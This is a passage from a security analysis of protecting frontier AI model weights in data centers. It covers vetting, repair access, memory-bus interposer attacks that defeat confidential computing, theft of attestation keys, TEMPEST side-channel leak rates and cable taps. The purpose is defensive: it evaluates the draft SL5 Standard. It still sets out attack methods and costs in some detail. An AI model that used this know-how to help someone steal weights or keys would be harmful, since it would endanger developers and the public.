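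The draft leaves open whether private vetting can suffice for SL5. In June 2026, three months after the draft was published, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Just Security reports that the memorandum lists personnel vetting as one form of help. Just Security proposes that the government withhold sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would keep the information from any spy at the company, but an employee rejected by mistake would have little basis for contesting the decision. The help may not extend to technicians in rented halls, because they often work for the landlord or one of its contractors.

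The evidence so far suggests that private vetting is adequate against criminals and many disgruntled employees, but not on its own against an OC5 operation that can supply its agent with a clean past. Government checks would help only with agents the government already has some reason to suspect. Thiergart and colleagues implicitly accept this, since they cite the limits of private vetting as one reason for two-person approval of sensitive operations.

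### Repairs in a hall where parts fail every day

Strict entry rules can slow down repairs, and some hardware is always broken in a hall with 100,000 AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. A small access list makes the delays longer if the people on it are asleep or at another site. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

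Longer waits for repairs leave more servers idle. Suppose that 5 percent of the 100,000 accelerators need a hands-on repair each year, and that each repair idles a server containing eight accelerators. That makes 5,000 repairs a year, or about 14 a day. The average number of idle servers is this daily rate multiplied by the average wait in days. The 5 percent failure rate is an assumption, and the results scale with it.

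| Average wait for a repair | Idle servers | Idle accelerators | Share of the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7 | 55 | 0.05% |
| 1 week | 96 | 770 | 0.8% |
| 15 days (racks opened once a month) | 205 | 1,640 | 1.6% |
| 45 days (racks opened once a quarter) | 616 | 4,930 | 4.9% |

Waiting 12 hours for a second cleared person would idle only about 0.5 percent of the hall on average, even if each failure idled a whole rack of 72 accelerators. In a large training run, however, thousands of accelerators work in step, and a single failure can interrupt all of them. Operators therefore keep spare machines and restart the job on those, so slow repairs become a problem when the spares run out.

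The NIST catalog warns organizations to consider cases that need an immediate response before they require two people for everything. For example, staff can't wait for a second person from another building when coolant is leaking. A site that follows the SL5 Standard therefore needs at least two cleared people on every shift, which adds to its staffing costs.

Operators can reduce visits by sealing the racks and leaving broken servers until a scheduled opening. Crews then enter in planned groups, with escorts and inspectors ready, and any opening at another time is suspicious. Under the table's assumptions, monthly openings appear acceptable, while quarterly ones would waste nearly 5% of the hall. The loss falls sharply if a server can keep running with seven of its eight accelerators.

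Robots could swap out drives or network parts without anyone entering the hall. A robot can't be bribed, but someone has to repair it, and an attacker who took over its software could handle hardware inside the sealed area. Robots work best with parts that slide out easily, so server makers would have to design their hardware that way. It is unclear how much of the repair work at an AI campus robots could take over.

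The most useful change may be to keep unencrypted weights away from repairs. The operator would move the work to another machine, erase the keys and memory, and only then unlock the rack. After the repair, the machine would have to pass a cryptographic check that it is running approved firmware before it received a key again. Google already describes several of these steps, including moving work, wiping data and, where the hardware supports it, checking a device before it joins the system. Technicians would then work only on machines with no weights to steal, so they wouldn't need a place on the small access list.

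Emptying the machine protects the weights during the repair but not afterward. The technician could leave behind an altered part that collects data once the machine is back in use, and a firmware check may not detect it. Emptying the machine makes it safer to have more technicians, but someone who understands the hardware still has to watch the work and inspect the result.

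## Physical attacks on servers, drives and memory

An attacker who reaches a rack has already passed the guards, the badge readers and any search at the door, so the remaining defenses are in the server itself. The operator can close ports, encrypt drives and install sensors that report an open case, and many current processors can encrypt memory.

Cloud companies describe in some detail how they protect ports and drives. The most useful evidence on memory comes from university researchers, who since 2025 have repeatedly defeated the memory protection in current server processors with cheap hardware.

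### The last meter before the machine

Google uses the term "physical-to-logical space" for everything between a person within reach of a machine and the software running on it. Door controls no longer help once someone is that close, and software permissions don't stop them from taking the hardware apart.

Google's May 2024 account lists three controls for this space, starting with hardened hardware. Google removes or disables exposed ports and uses firmware, the built-in software that starts a device before the operating system loads, to lock the rest. Where the hardware allows, a new device must prove its identity before joining the system. These measures should defeat the cheap USB tools on RAND's list but do less against someone who opens the case and works on the circuit board.

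Google's anomaly detection is meant to catch people who tamper with its servers. Small computers inside each machine report login attempts, newly inserted devices and enclosure alarms. An attacker who took over one of these computers could suppress its reports, so some machines have a security chip that lets the small computer prove it started with genuine firmware. This gives Google better reason to trust the reports, but the chip can't detect a change that no sensor measures.

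The third control, which Google calls "system self-defense", is its automatic response to a tampering alarm. Separately, Google automatically checks whether each server started with the intended software, and removes or repairs those that fail. Only servers that pass can get the credentials they need to communicate on the production network.

A web service that runs on many interchangeable machines can easily move work away from a suspicious rack, but isolating one rack during a training run could stop all the others until the run restarts from a checkpoint. An operator that has lost several days to false alarms will be tempted to make the detection system less sensitive.

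*Building core strength* (Farag and Plybon, 2023) listed a fourth control, task-based access, under which Google would let people open a secure rack enclosure only if they had a valid reason that expired after a set time. The May 2024 account no longer lists it. Google may have abandoned the control or merged it with its general entry rules. Without a rule for each rack, a technician with permission to enter the hall has access to every unlocked rack, not just the machines on the work order.

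### Locked-down hosts and discarded drives

The three large cloud companies all restrict what their own staff can do on a running machine, and all have rules for old drives.

| | Google | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to running systems | Approved requests, through tools that allow only certain commands | No login to Nitro hosts; a limited set of logged commands | Temporary access on request |
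| Stored data | Encrypted before it reaches the drive | Local drives encrypted by Nitro hardware, which keeps the keys | Encrypted by default |
| Discarded drives | Wiped with two independent checks, or shredded on site | Sanitized or destroyed before leaving AWS's control | Wiped, or destroyed if wiping is impossible |

Nitro is AWS's system of separate cards and chips that handle networking, storage and management for its servers. AWS states that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. Google's staff reach production services through intermediary programs, and risky commands need a second person's approval. Both designs protect well against a dishonest remote administrator, but neither prevents a technician from physically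 accessing a circuit board.

Google encrypts data before writing it to a drive, so malicious firmware on the drive can read only encrypted data. AWS destroys the encryption keys for a server's local drives when a customer stops using the machine, which makes the contents unreadable even if no one wipes the drives.

Wiping and shredding protect against mistakes in this scheme, such as a drive that somebody set up without encryption. Suppose the hall from the repair example, with 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight, has eight drives per server, and 1 percent of drives fail each year. Staff would then handle 1,000 failed drives a year, or almost three a day, and each is a chance for a mistake. A broken drive may not respond to a wipe command, so Google shreds, on site, any device that doesn't pass its cleaning process.

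A technician could still shred a blank drive and keep the real one. Google says it tracks each drive throughout its life, which would expose a swap if someone checks that the drive at the shredder has the same serial number as the one removed from the server.

### How confidential computing handles the weights

Confidential computing takes over from drive encryption once the server loads the model. It relies on a sealed area of the machine, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, or TEE. With an Intel processor and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests, a developer could load a model as follows:

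1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a server it controls.
2. The cloud machine starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and management software never hold.
3. The processor and the accelerator each produce a signed report on their hardware, firmware and software. This is attestation.
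4. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the reports with the versions it trusts. If they match, it sends the weight key into the confidential virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send to each other.
6. The accelerator decrypts the weights and keeps them in its own memory while the model runs.

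*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as protected throughout, including in accelerator memory. *CloakLM* (2026) specifies that the weights are unencrypted in that memory and that the hardware controls which programs may read them. Encrypting the memory would slow the accelerator too much, because it reads the weights for every calculation.

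Unencrypted weights are harder to read physically from accelerator memory than from ordinary server memory. Nvidia mounts accelerator memory in the same package as the processor cores, so there is no slot where an intruder could insert a device. Reading it physically would probably require taking the package apart in a laboratory, and the contents disappear when the power goes off. Ordinary server memory comes on separate modules that an intruder could pull out by hand, and researchers have focused their attacks on it.

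### Four attacks on the memory bus

Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks on the memory bus, the electrical connections between a processor and its memory modules. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the previous one.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Protection defeated | Main result |
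|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Theft of the key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation keys on Intel and other signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX; a smaller effect on AMD |

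SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, as a developer would need for a large model.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Some of them had published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, which the chip makers countered with software fixes. The Battering RAM board bypasses those fixes. KU Leuven says an attacker could get to the motherboard through, for example, data center maintenance staff, and that the attack can leave no trace.

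In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University only observed traffic on the memory bus. They extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to DDR5. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts and argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

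Their equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that works at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. The board stops some new data from reaching memory, so the processor keeps reading old data that still decrypts correctly.

Two design choices made these attacks possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to deterministic encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeats and gradually work out secrets. DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness check, which would let the processor detect whether it is reading the latest version of the data.

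An earlier form of SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that chip makers weakened the encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte. Large AI models need the extra capacity. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so servers that developers buy today will probably stay exposed until they replace them.

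The researchers worked on machines they controlled, and none stole weights from an AI company. The attacks require control of the server's software as well as a board. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* explains that the attacker must already have this control, and the TEE.fail team modified the operating system on its test machines. At a commercial site, a technician would usually need help from an administrator or a hacker. Installing a board also normally requires shutting the server down and opening its case, and sensors like Google's could detect both.

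The equipment costs no more than RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur operation (OC1), and skill is increasingly less of a barrier because DDRop's design and code are public. The attacker still has to get someone to the rack with control of the right machine, but that is well within the capability of an OC4 operation that can recruit two insiders.

### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD classify these attacks as outside their products' threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist, and don't dispute the findings. After Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because it had already stated in 2021 that this encryption gives only limited protection against physical attackers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds three newer Xeon generations to the list of affected processors and keeps the same position.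 AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Both companies responded to DDRop the same way.

Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeons as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data, so it does not detect an observer who only reads the memory bus.

The companies published these limits in advance, so a careful buyer could have known about them. But confidential computing is sold as a way to use a cloud provider without having to trust it, and the provider controls the building. Excluding physical attacks therefore excludes much of what a dishonest provider could do. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, which is sound advice but requires much of the trust that confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary.

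At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing that resists physical attack. Intel and AMD say their affected processors don't provide this, so a developer that uses them needs another way to meet the goal.

### A stolen key works in any building

Attestation proves that a chip with a genuine key signed a report about certain software, but not where the chip is or who has physical access to it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports, and TEE.fail showed that these reports can come from any processor. The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran their work without protection.

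An attacker could therefore start outside the guarded hall by buying a server with the same kind of processor, extracting its key and using that key to pose as a trusted machine. If the developer's key server accepted a report signed with the extracted key, it would release the key to the weights. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, and the SL5 Standard's ban on outside connections would make that connection much harder to get.

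The best defense is to list the specific processors inside the guarded building and have the key server refuse every other machine, even one whose attestation report passes every check. An attacker then needs a key from one of the developer's own machines, and so has to get past the guards. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, along with checks on a machine's location, and several blockchain projects are adopting them. Intel similarly notes that owners can identify their machines through the certificates they hold.

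Lists of approved machines may not solve every problem with attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the protocol that links attestation to an encrypted connection. A client could verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A list could also fail to stop the attack if the evidence came from an approved machine. A developer can reduce the risk by giving each machine its own secret during a supervised installation, so that the key server doesn't rely on attestation alone.

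### Attacks that need no physical access

Confidential computing has also failed against attacks it is supposed to prevent. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. A dishonest cloud host could use it to read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, using only software and with a reported success rate of 100 percent. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates.

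In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same part of AMD's design, with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An update can fix the vulnerability, but an attacker who already has the secret could keep signing reports that the machine is up to date.

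Despite these cases, the technology still makes it harder for an administrator with full control of the host to read a customer's memory. The administrator could otherwise read it directly, but now needs an unpatched flaw or an accomplice at the rack. Still, a valid attestation report doesn't prove that a developer's weights are safe.

### Why guards and confidential computing need each other

| Attacker | Confidential computing | Building security |
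|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Helps | No effect |
| Remote administrator or hacker | Helps, unless the processor has a software flaw | No effect |
| Thief who takes a drive | Little effect; drive encryption does the work | Helps |
| Technician without control of the software | Helps; the published bus attacks need both | Helps |
| Technician working with an administrator | Known attacks can defeat it | Main defense |
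| Outsider with a key from another machine | No effect without a list of approved machines | No effect without the same list |

Neither physical security nor confidential computing stops every attack in the table. Guards can't see an administrator copying memory remotely, and two insiders with an hour at the rack can defeat the encryption on an affected processor. A cloud company that cites confidential computing to justify lighter security in the data hall has misunderstood what the chip makers promise.

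Physical security and confidential computing reinforce each other. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are better protected from these attacks, since someone has to install the board. Confidential computing reduces the risk from most remote staff, so the operator can concentrate on the few people who touch the hardware. Keeping those people away from accounts that control the host software is especially worthwhile, because an attacker then has to recruit both someone with hardware access and someone with control of the host software.

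Habryka asked whether a cloud provider could extract Claude's weights if its senior executives backed the attempt. Confidential computing on these processors would not rule it out, because the provider controls both the data hall and the host software. It could therefore combine the physical access and software control the attack requires without recruiting anyone. A developer that wants protection from its own cloud provider needs different hardware, its own guards in the data hall, or both.

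### What the SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want to take the server's main processor out of the chain of trust. In their draft, the accelerator would receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally, and encrypt them again before anything left. They compare one commercial product, Blackwell, with these requirements.

| SL5 requirement | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the host can't override it | Isolation that depends on the main processor's protected area |
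| Encryption on every link between accelerators | Available |
| The accelerator proves its identity and firmware without trusting the host | Signed reports, but combined with the main processor's |
| Only signed code runs, including the individual operations of a model | Code checks that depend on the main processor |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Access control; commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |

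An accelerator that protects weights independently of the main processor addresses the weakness that TEE.fail exposed. If unencrypted weights never enter ordinary server memory, a board on the memory bus can collect only encrypted ones. Attacking the processor's attestation key is also much less useful if the accelerator can prove its own identity.

In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Rubin platform would extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including main processors, accelerators and the links between them. This helps protect against software attacks and tapped cables, but a larger protected area doesn't by itself resist tampering.

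Encrypted links are the requirement closest to being met. If Google's exemption for high-performance traffic inside a building covered accelerators in a Weight Enclave, this requirement would rule it out. Signed code is a harder requirement to meet because an attacker who controls the host might combine several approved operations to leak the weights, even though each operation is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, or merging operations into larger blocks that the developer has checked. They leave open in their appendix whether either approach will work for training and research.

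Tamper protection is the least developed part of the draft. The draft requires it for the compute cores and accelerator memory, and lists erasing data as a possible response to tampering. It leaves the mechanism to each organization's risk assessment, so one developer could install a simple switch on the case while another seals the whole board. The draft also calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but the features it names are memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks. It would benefit from a test in which specialists physically attack a few of the chips.

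Banks already use sealed modules that erase their keys when someone opens them. Those modules produce little heat, but a Blackwell accelerator draws roughly a kilowatt, and any enclosure has to let that heat out. Wrapping each accelerator in a tamper-detecting mesh may therefore be impractical. A locked rack with sensors on every panel is easier to build, and Google's system shows how an alarm can trigger the erasure. The operator would still have to clear the machines before each repair.

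A developer can't add most of these features after buying the chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need the requirements during the design phase, years before delivery, and they list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. A developer that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 may have to use chips that are already designed and rely on guards and sealed racks to make up for the missing features.

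## Signals that leak from equipment and cables

A machine's radio emissions, power draw, sound and light can vary with the data it is handling. Someone who never opens the machine can use these side channels to learn what it is doing. TEMPEST began as the US National Security Agency's code name for this problem and now refers to the study and prevention of such leaks.

*Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), traces the problem to World War II. Bell Labs was testing a machine that encrypted teletype messages for the US military when an engineer noticed that a distant oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, reacted to it. By studying the display, he could read the original message. The message leaked because the machine had to handle it in unencrypted form, and a server has a similar weakness once it decrypts a model's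 weights.

### How the signals carry information

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains how radio signals from a GPU, the most common type of AI accelerator, reveal its activity. Parts such as the memory clock emit a steady signal. As a model runs, its memory use makes that signal stronger or weaker, much as an AM station varies the strength of its signal to carry a voice.

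The current a server draws also changes with its work, and someone with a sensor on the supply line can record those changes from outside the room. Sound and light can leak information too. A recording of someone typing can reveal a password, and in 2022 researchers recovered speech from the tiny vibrations of a light bulb. In 2020, others reconstructed a screen's contents from the emissions of its video cable. A server hall has few screens or keyboards, so these last attacks matter more for researchers' offices, which the SL5 Standard also places in Red Zones.

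Some leaks are accidental, and the attacker only records what the equipment emits. In others, malicious software varies the machine's workload so that its emissions encode a secret. Deliberate leaks are usually faster and easier to decode, but the attacker first has to get software onto the machine and give it access to the secret.

### Why keys are easier to steal than weights

Suppose that equipment leaks 1,000 bits per second. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits:

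8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 billion seconds, or about 254 years

A 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second to leak. This is why RAND treats such leaks as a way to steal keys rather than the weights.

The table compares this assumed rate with the rates of deliberate leaks that researchers have demonstrated. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) measured the slowest. The two fastest come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a literature survey by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

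| Leak | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field of a GPU's power cable | 133 | 1.9 seconds | 1,900 years |
| Assumed rate | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
| Radio signal from ordinary memory, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 0.003 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound through a steel plate, with purpose-built devices on it | 17.4 million | Almost instant | 5 days |

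The size argument does not hold for the last row, where an attacker who can install transmitters could extract the weights in days. But the ultrasound experiment sent data through only 6 cm of steel, and someone able to attach devices to both sides of a wall may find it easier to steal a drive.

The argument is also weaker for small targets. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies adapt an openly available model by training a small set of additional weights, and that a thief needs to steal only those. Leaking ten million such weights, at 16 bits each, would take 44 hours at 1,000 bits per second. This shortcut doesn't work against a frontier model whose original weights are also secret.

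### What researchers have measured on AI chips

Accidental leaks are much slower than the table suggests, because the attacker has to infer each weight from many recordings. *Kraken* and *Peering Inside the Black-Box* report the most relevant recent measurements. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BarraCUDA.

| Attack | Target | Receiver and distance | What it recovered |
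|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer | Probe near the GPU core | Weights, from about 15 million recordings over 10 days |
| *Kraken*, close range | Jetson Orin Nano, a newer model | Probe at the exposed chip | All 288 weights in one layer of a small network |
| *Kraken*, longer range | RTX 4090 gaming card running a small language model | Antenna 1 m away, behind glass | Faint signals that depend on the weights |
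| *Peering Inside the Black-Box* | Five gaming cards | Antenna and receiver in a backpack, up to 6 m away | Architecture, but no weights |
| *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* | Three gaming cards | Magnetic sensor up to 35 cm away | Data that malicious software deliberately sent |

The close-range *Kraken* attack typically needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings, far fewer than BarraCUDA. But it recovered only one layer, and a terabyte of 8-bit weights contains about 3.5 billion times as many weights as that layer. The researchers also chose inputs that made the calculations easier to separate, a method they say won't work against language models.

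Horvath and colleagues tried to recover a model weight from signals recorded one meter away. They assumed that they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and searched for the last one among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They describe exploiting this leak as "not yet practical" and say metal shielding would stop it.

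A model's architecture leaks much more readily than its weights. From a meter away, Xiao and colleagues identified the type of layer being run with 97.6 percent accuracy. Accuracy was above 86 percent at five meters but fell to 42 percent at seven, and a concrete wall made little difference. Recordings averaged 0.12 seconds. Knowing the architecture would help a thief run stolen weights.

None of these experiments attacked a rack of data center accelerators. Larger machines have more metal around them and more chips running at once, but they also draw far more power. The results are good evidence that AI chips leak signals, but they provide little evidence of how far those signals would carry from a data center hall.

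### Noise, distance and planted sensors

Jaikaran and Benson give reasons to doubt that an attacker would try to exploit leaked signals. In a cloud data center, many machines run at once and mask each other's signals, and the sites are already physically hardened and far from the public. Ordinary hacking also usually gives attackers direct access to data, so they need indirect methods only in unusual circumstances.

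The experiments were done at distances of a few meters, while the fence of a large campus may be hundreds of meters from the nearest rack. This is a strong reason to doubt that a receiver outside the fence would work. Jaikaran and Benson put the range of a well-placed antenna at up to a mile with little interference, but detecting a signal at that distance is much easier than extracting a key from it.

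Masking is less certain because it works best when machines do unrelated work, and in a training run thousands of accelerators carry out similar steps together. Their signals might add up and make the timing of those steps easier to see. Xiao and colleagues expect GPUs that share a model to produce separate signals and suggest using several antennas to distinguish them, but they have not tested this.

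Distance doesn't protect equipment from a sensor planted nearby. A technician could leave one near a rack, and a tenant in a colocation building could put one on the other side of a shared wall. At that range, the target's signal is stronger relative to the noise. A foreign intelligence service may prefer to collect signals this way because it doesn't have to risk discovery by putting malware on the target machine.

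Planted sensors are most useful to someone who can get near the servers but can't open them, for example in a power room or beside a cable tray. A person who can open a server has better options, such as the memory boards that defeat confidential computing. A sensor inside a shielded room can't easily transmit its recordings by radio, so someone may have to return for it, and the device sweeps RAND recommends could find it first.

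### Tapped cables

Cables are the main exception to the size argument, because they can carry the weights at full speed. A tap on a link running at 400 gigabits per second could copy a terabyte in 20 seconds if the data were unencrypted. Copper cables radiate signals that a nearby sensor can pick up. Optical fiber emits almost no radio waves, but a slight bend lets some light escape, which a clip-on device can read without cutting the fiber.

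Encryption is the main defense, and the SL5 Standard requires it between accelerators. Between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. An encryption device can itself leak, as the Bell Labs machine did. The draft requires certification to FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. According to Jaikaran and Benson, the previous version of that standard mentioned TEMPEST but the current one doesn't, so the certificate isn't proof that a device has passed a TEMPEST test.

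The draft also requires protected cable runs under CNSSI 7003, a US government instruction on hardened conduits and alarms for communication lines. SCIF rules require these only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic. The extra protection is worthwhile because an attacker could record encrypted traffic now and try to break it later.

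A hardened conduit is practical between two buildings on a campus, but probably not along the whole route from a data center to an office in another state. The draft's summary mentions protected runs only for "nearby connections", but the detailed requirement has no distance limit. A later version needs to clarify whether the requirement covers long-distance connections, because that affects whether researchers can work remotely.

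### Shielding requirements and their limits

RAND's SL4 protection against eavesdropping also covers the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and SL5 adds advanced measures against side channels. The SL5 Standard is more specific about what to build:

| SL5 Standard requirement | What it blocks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding around the Red Zone | Radio signals leaving the area | Sensors already inside; magnetic fields at short range |
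| Dedicated power conditioning | Signals in the supply lines | Must still let the supply current through |
| Soundproofed perimeter | Speech and equipment noise | Vibrations in pipes and floors |
| Racks shielded to NSA 94-106 in Weight Enclaves | Radio signals reaching a sensor in the hall | Openings for power, cooling and data |

The magnetic leak in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* passed through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. It reached only 35 cm, so an operator can counter it by keeping equipment well away from the outer wall. Xiao and colleagues also built a radio version that reached 14 meters, but shielding can block it.

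Power lines are harder to protect. A filter has to let the 60 Hz supply through, and MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. Those signals can leak data slowly, which is enough to steal keys. Malicious software has sent 1,000 bits per second through power lines by varying a processor's workload. MIRI suggests adding electrical noise that the operator's own sensors can subtract. However, MIRI's survey took only three weeks, and nobody has tested its full design in a data center.

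The draft calls for developers to build Red Zones according to its main TEMPEST reference, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, a 1992 US memorandum whose title describes it as laboratory test requirements. Cryptome's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1999), a transcription of the released version, notes that the government redacted about half of it. A developer without government help therefore can't read all the rules it is supposed to follow, and the rules it can read are mainly for testing equipment. The draft doesn't cite TEMPEST/2-95, the separate US guidelines on installing equipment.

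### How much shielding is enough

Thiergart and colleagues leave open how strongly the racks must weaken a signal, and whether they need to meet NSA 94-106 in full or only a reduced version. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate of any communication channel, helps show what is at stake:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten. The table assumes a 1-gigahertz band and a signal that would equal the noise in power without shielding.

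| Shielding | Maximum rate (bits per second) | One terabyte | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 2.2 hours | Almost instant |
| 60 dB | 1,440 | 176 years | 0.18 seconds |
| 100 dB | 0.14 | 1.8 million years | 30 minutes |

These are theoretical maximums for a deliberate leak, and real attackers would get much less. Under these assumptions, 60 dB of shielding is plenty to protect the weights but does little to protect a key. MIRI reports that some enclosures designed for NSA 94-106 achieve about 100 dB over a wide range of radio frequencies. A key could still theoretically leak from such an enclosure, so replacing keys often would also help.

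To save money, an operator could fully shield only the few racks that manage keys and use a reduced specification for the rest. But the draft also requires every accelerator in a Weight Enclave to store keys, so this is safe only if those keys are short-lived or useless on other machines. Shielding the room doesn't fully replace shielding the racks, because a sensor planted inside the room could still pick up their signals.

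It is also unclear which TEMPEST zone class applies to Red Zones, so an architect can't tell how much of a signal the walls have to block. The classes take into account how much a signal weakens through walls and distance before it reaches a place where a spy could plausibly receive it. A hall in the middle of a guarded campus might therefore need much less shielding than an office that shares a floor with another company.

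Thiergart and colleagues also haven't decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression shared between Red Zones. Pipes and power lines can carry signals through a shielded wall, so the designers need answers before they lay out the building. Adding the separation later would be disruptive and expensive.

### Commercial data halls

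Outside classified work, operators have little reason to take these measures. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that widely used standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on leaking signals outside classified environments. The standards reviewed include ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which cloud customers commonly rely on. A company can pass audits for both without anyone measuring the signals its equipment emits.

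The NIST catalog behind the SL5 Standard contains a control for emissions, so operators don't need to invent one. US defense sites also have a checklist item for emissions, STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), which lists failure to implement required countermeasures as a medium-severity finding. Government practice may be uneven, since Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform policy across federal agencies.

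Google, AWS and Microsoft describe guards, locks, cameras and searches, which make it harder to plant a sensor but don't weaken the signal a sensor would receive. It is unclear whether any of the three also shields its commercial halls. The controls in AWS's data centers for secret government work are weak evidence of what AWS does in the halls that other customers rent.

A hyperscaler could test much of the sceptics' argument by running a known model in a working hall and measuring what receivers can recover in the neighboring rooms and at the fence. The test should also include receivers inside the hall, where a planted sensor would be. If the noise hides everything useful, the company could reasonably spend the money on device sweeps and link encryption instead.

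## Shared clouds and dedicated facilities

Corrupt technicians, planted devices and stolen credentials threaten any data center, but they give an attacker more openings in a multi-tenant cloud. Its customers share repair technicians, power and cooling equipment, and often a single login system that controls all access. An attacker can therefore reach a developer's weights through people and systems that the developer neither chose nor manages.

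### What customers share

A foreign agency that recruits a cloud technician to steal a bank's data may also gain a way to reach an AI model in the same building. The model's developer can't shorten the list of people with access, because the cloud provider sets that list to serve every customer there.

Sharing a facility does offer some concealment, because an intruder may not know which of thousands of near-identical servers to open. This helps much less with a frontier model, because it runs on whole racks of accelerators that look nothing like ordinary servers.

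At SL3, RAND forbids keeping weights on machines that other organizations also use. The cloud network must also be dedicated to sensitive data, and RAND gives the example of AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least a separate room. RAND thinks "a more boutique service" than the standard cloud might be able to provide one.

The SL4 ban on third parties is a bigger obstacle than the room requirement. To the developer, the cloud company's technicians are third parties, so on a strict reading the developer would have to repair the machines in its rented room itself.

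Google runs its own most sensitive services, including some that manage encryption keys, only on dedicated machines. This suggests that its engineers don't rely completely on the several techniques Google has for isolating programs that share a machine.

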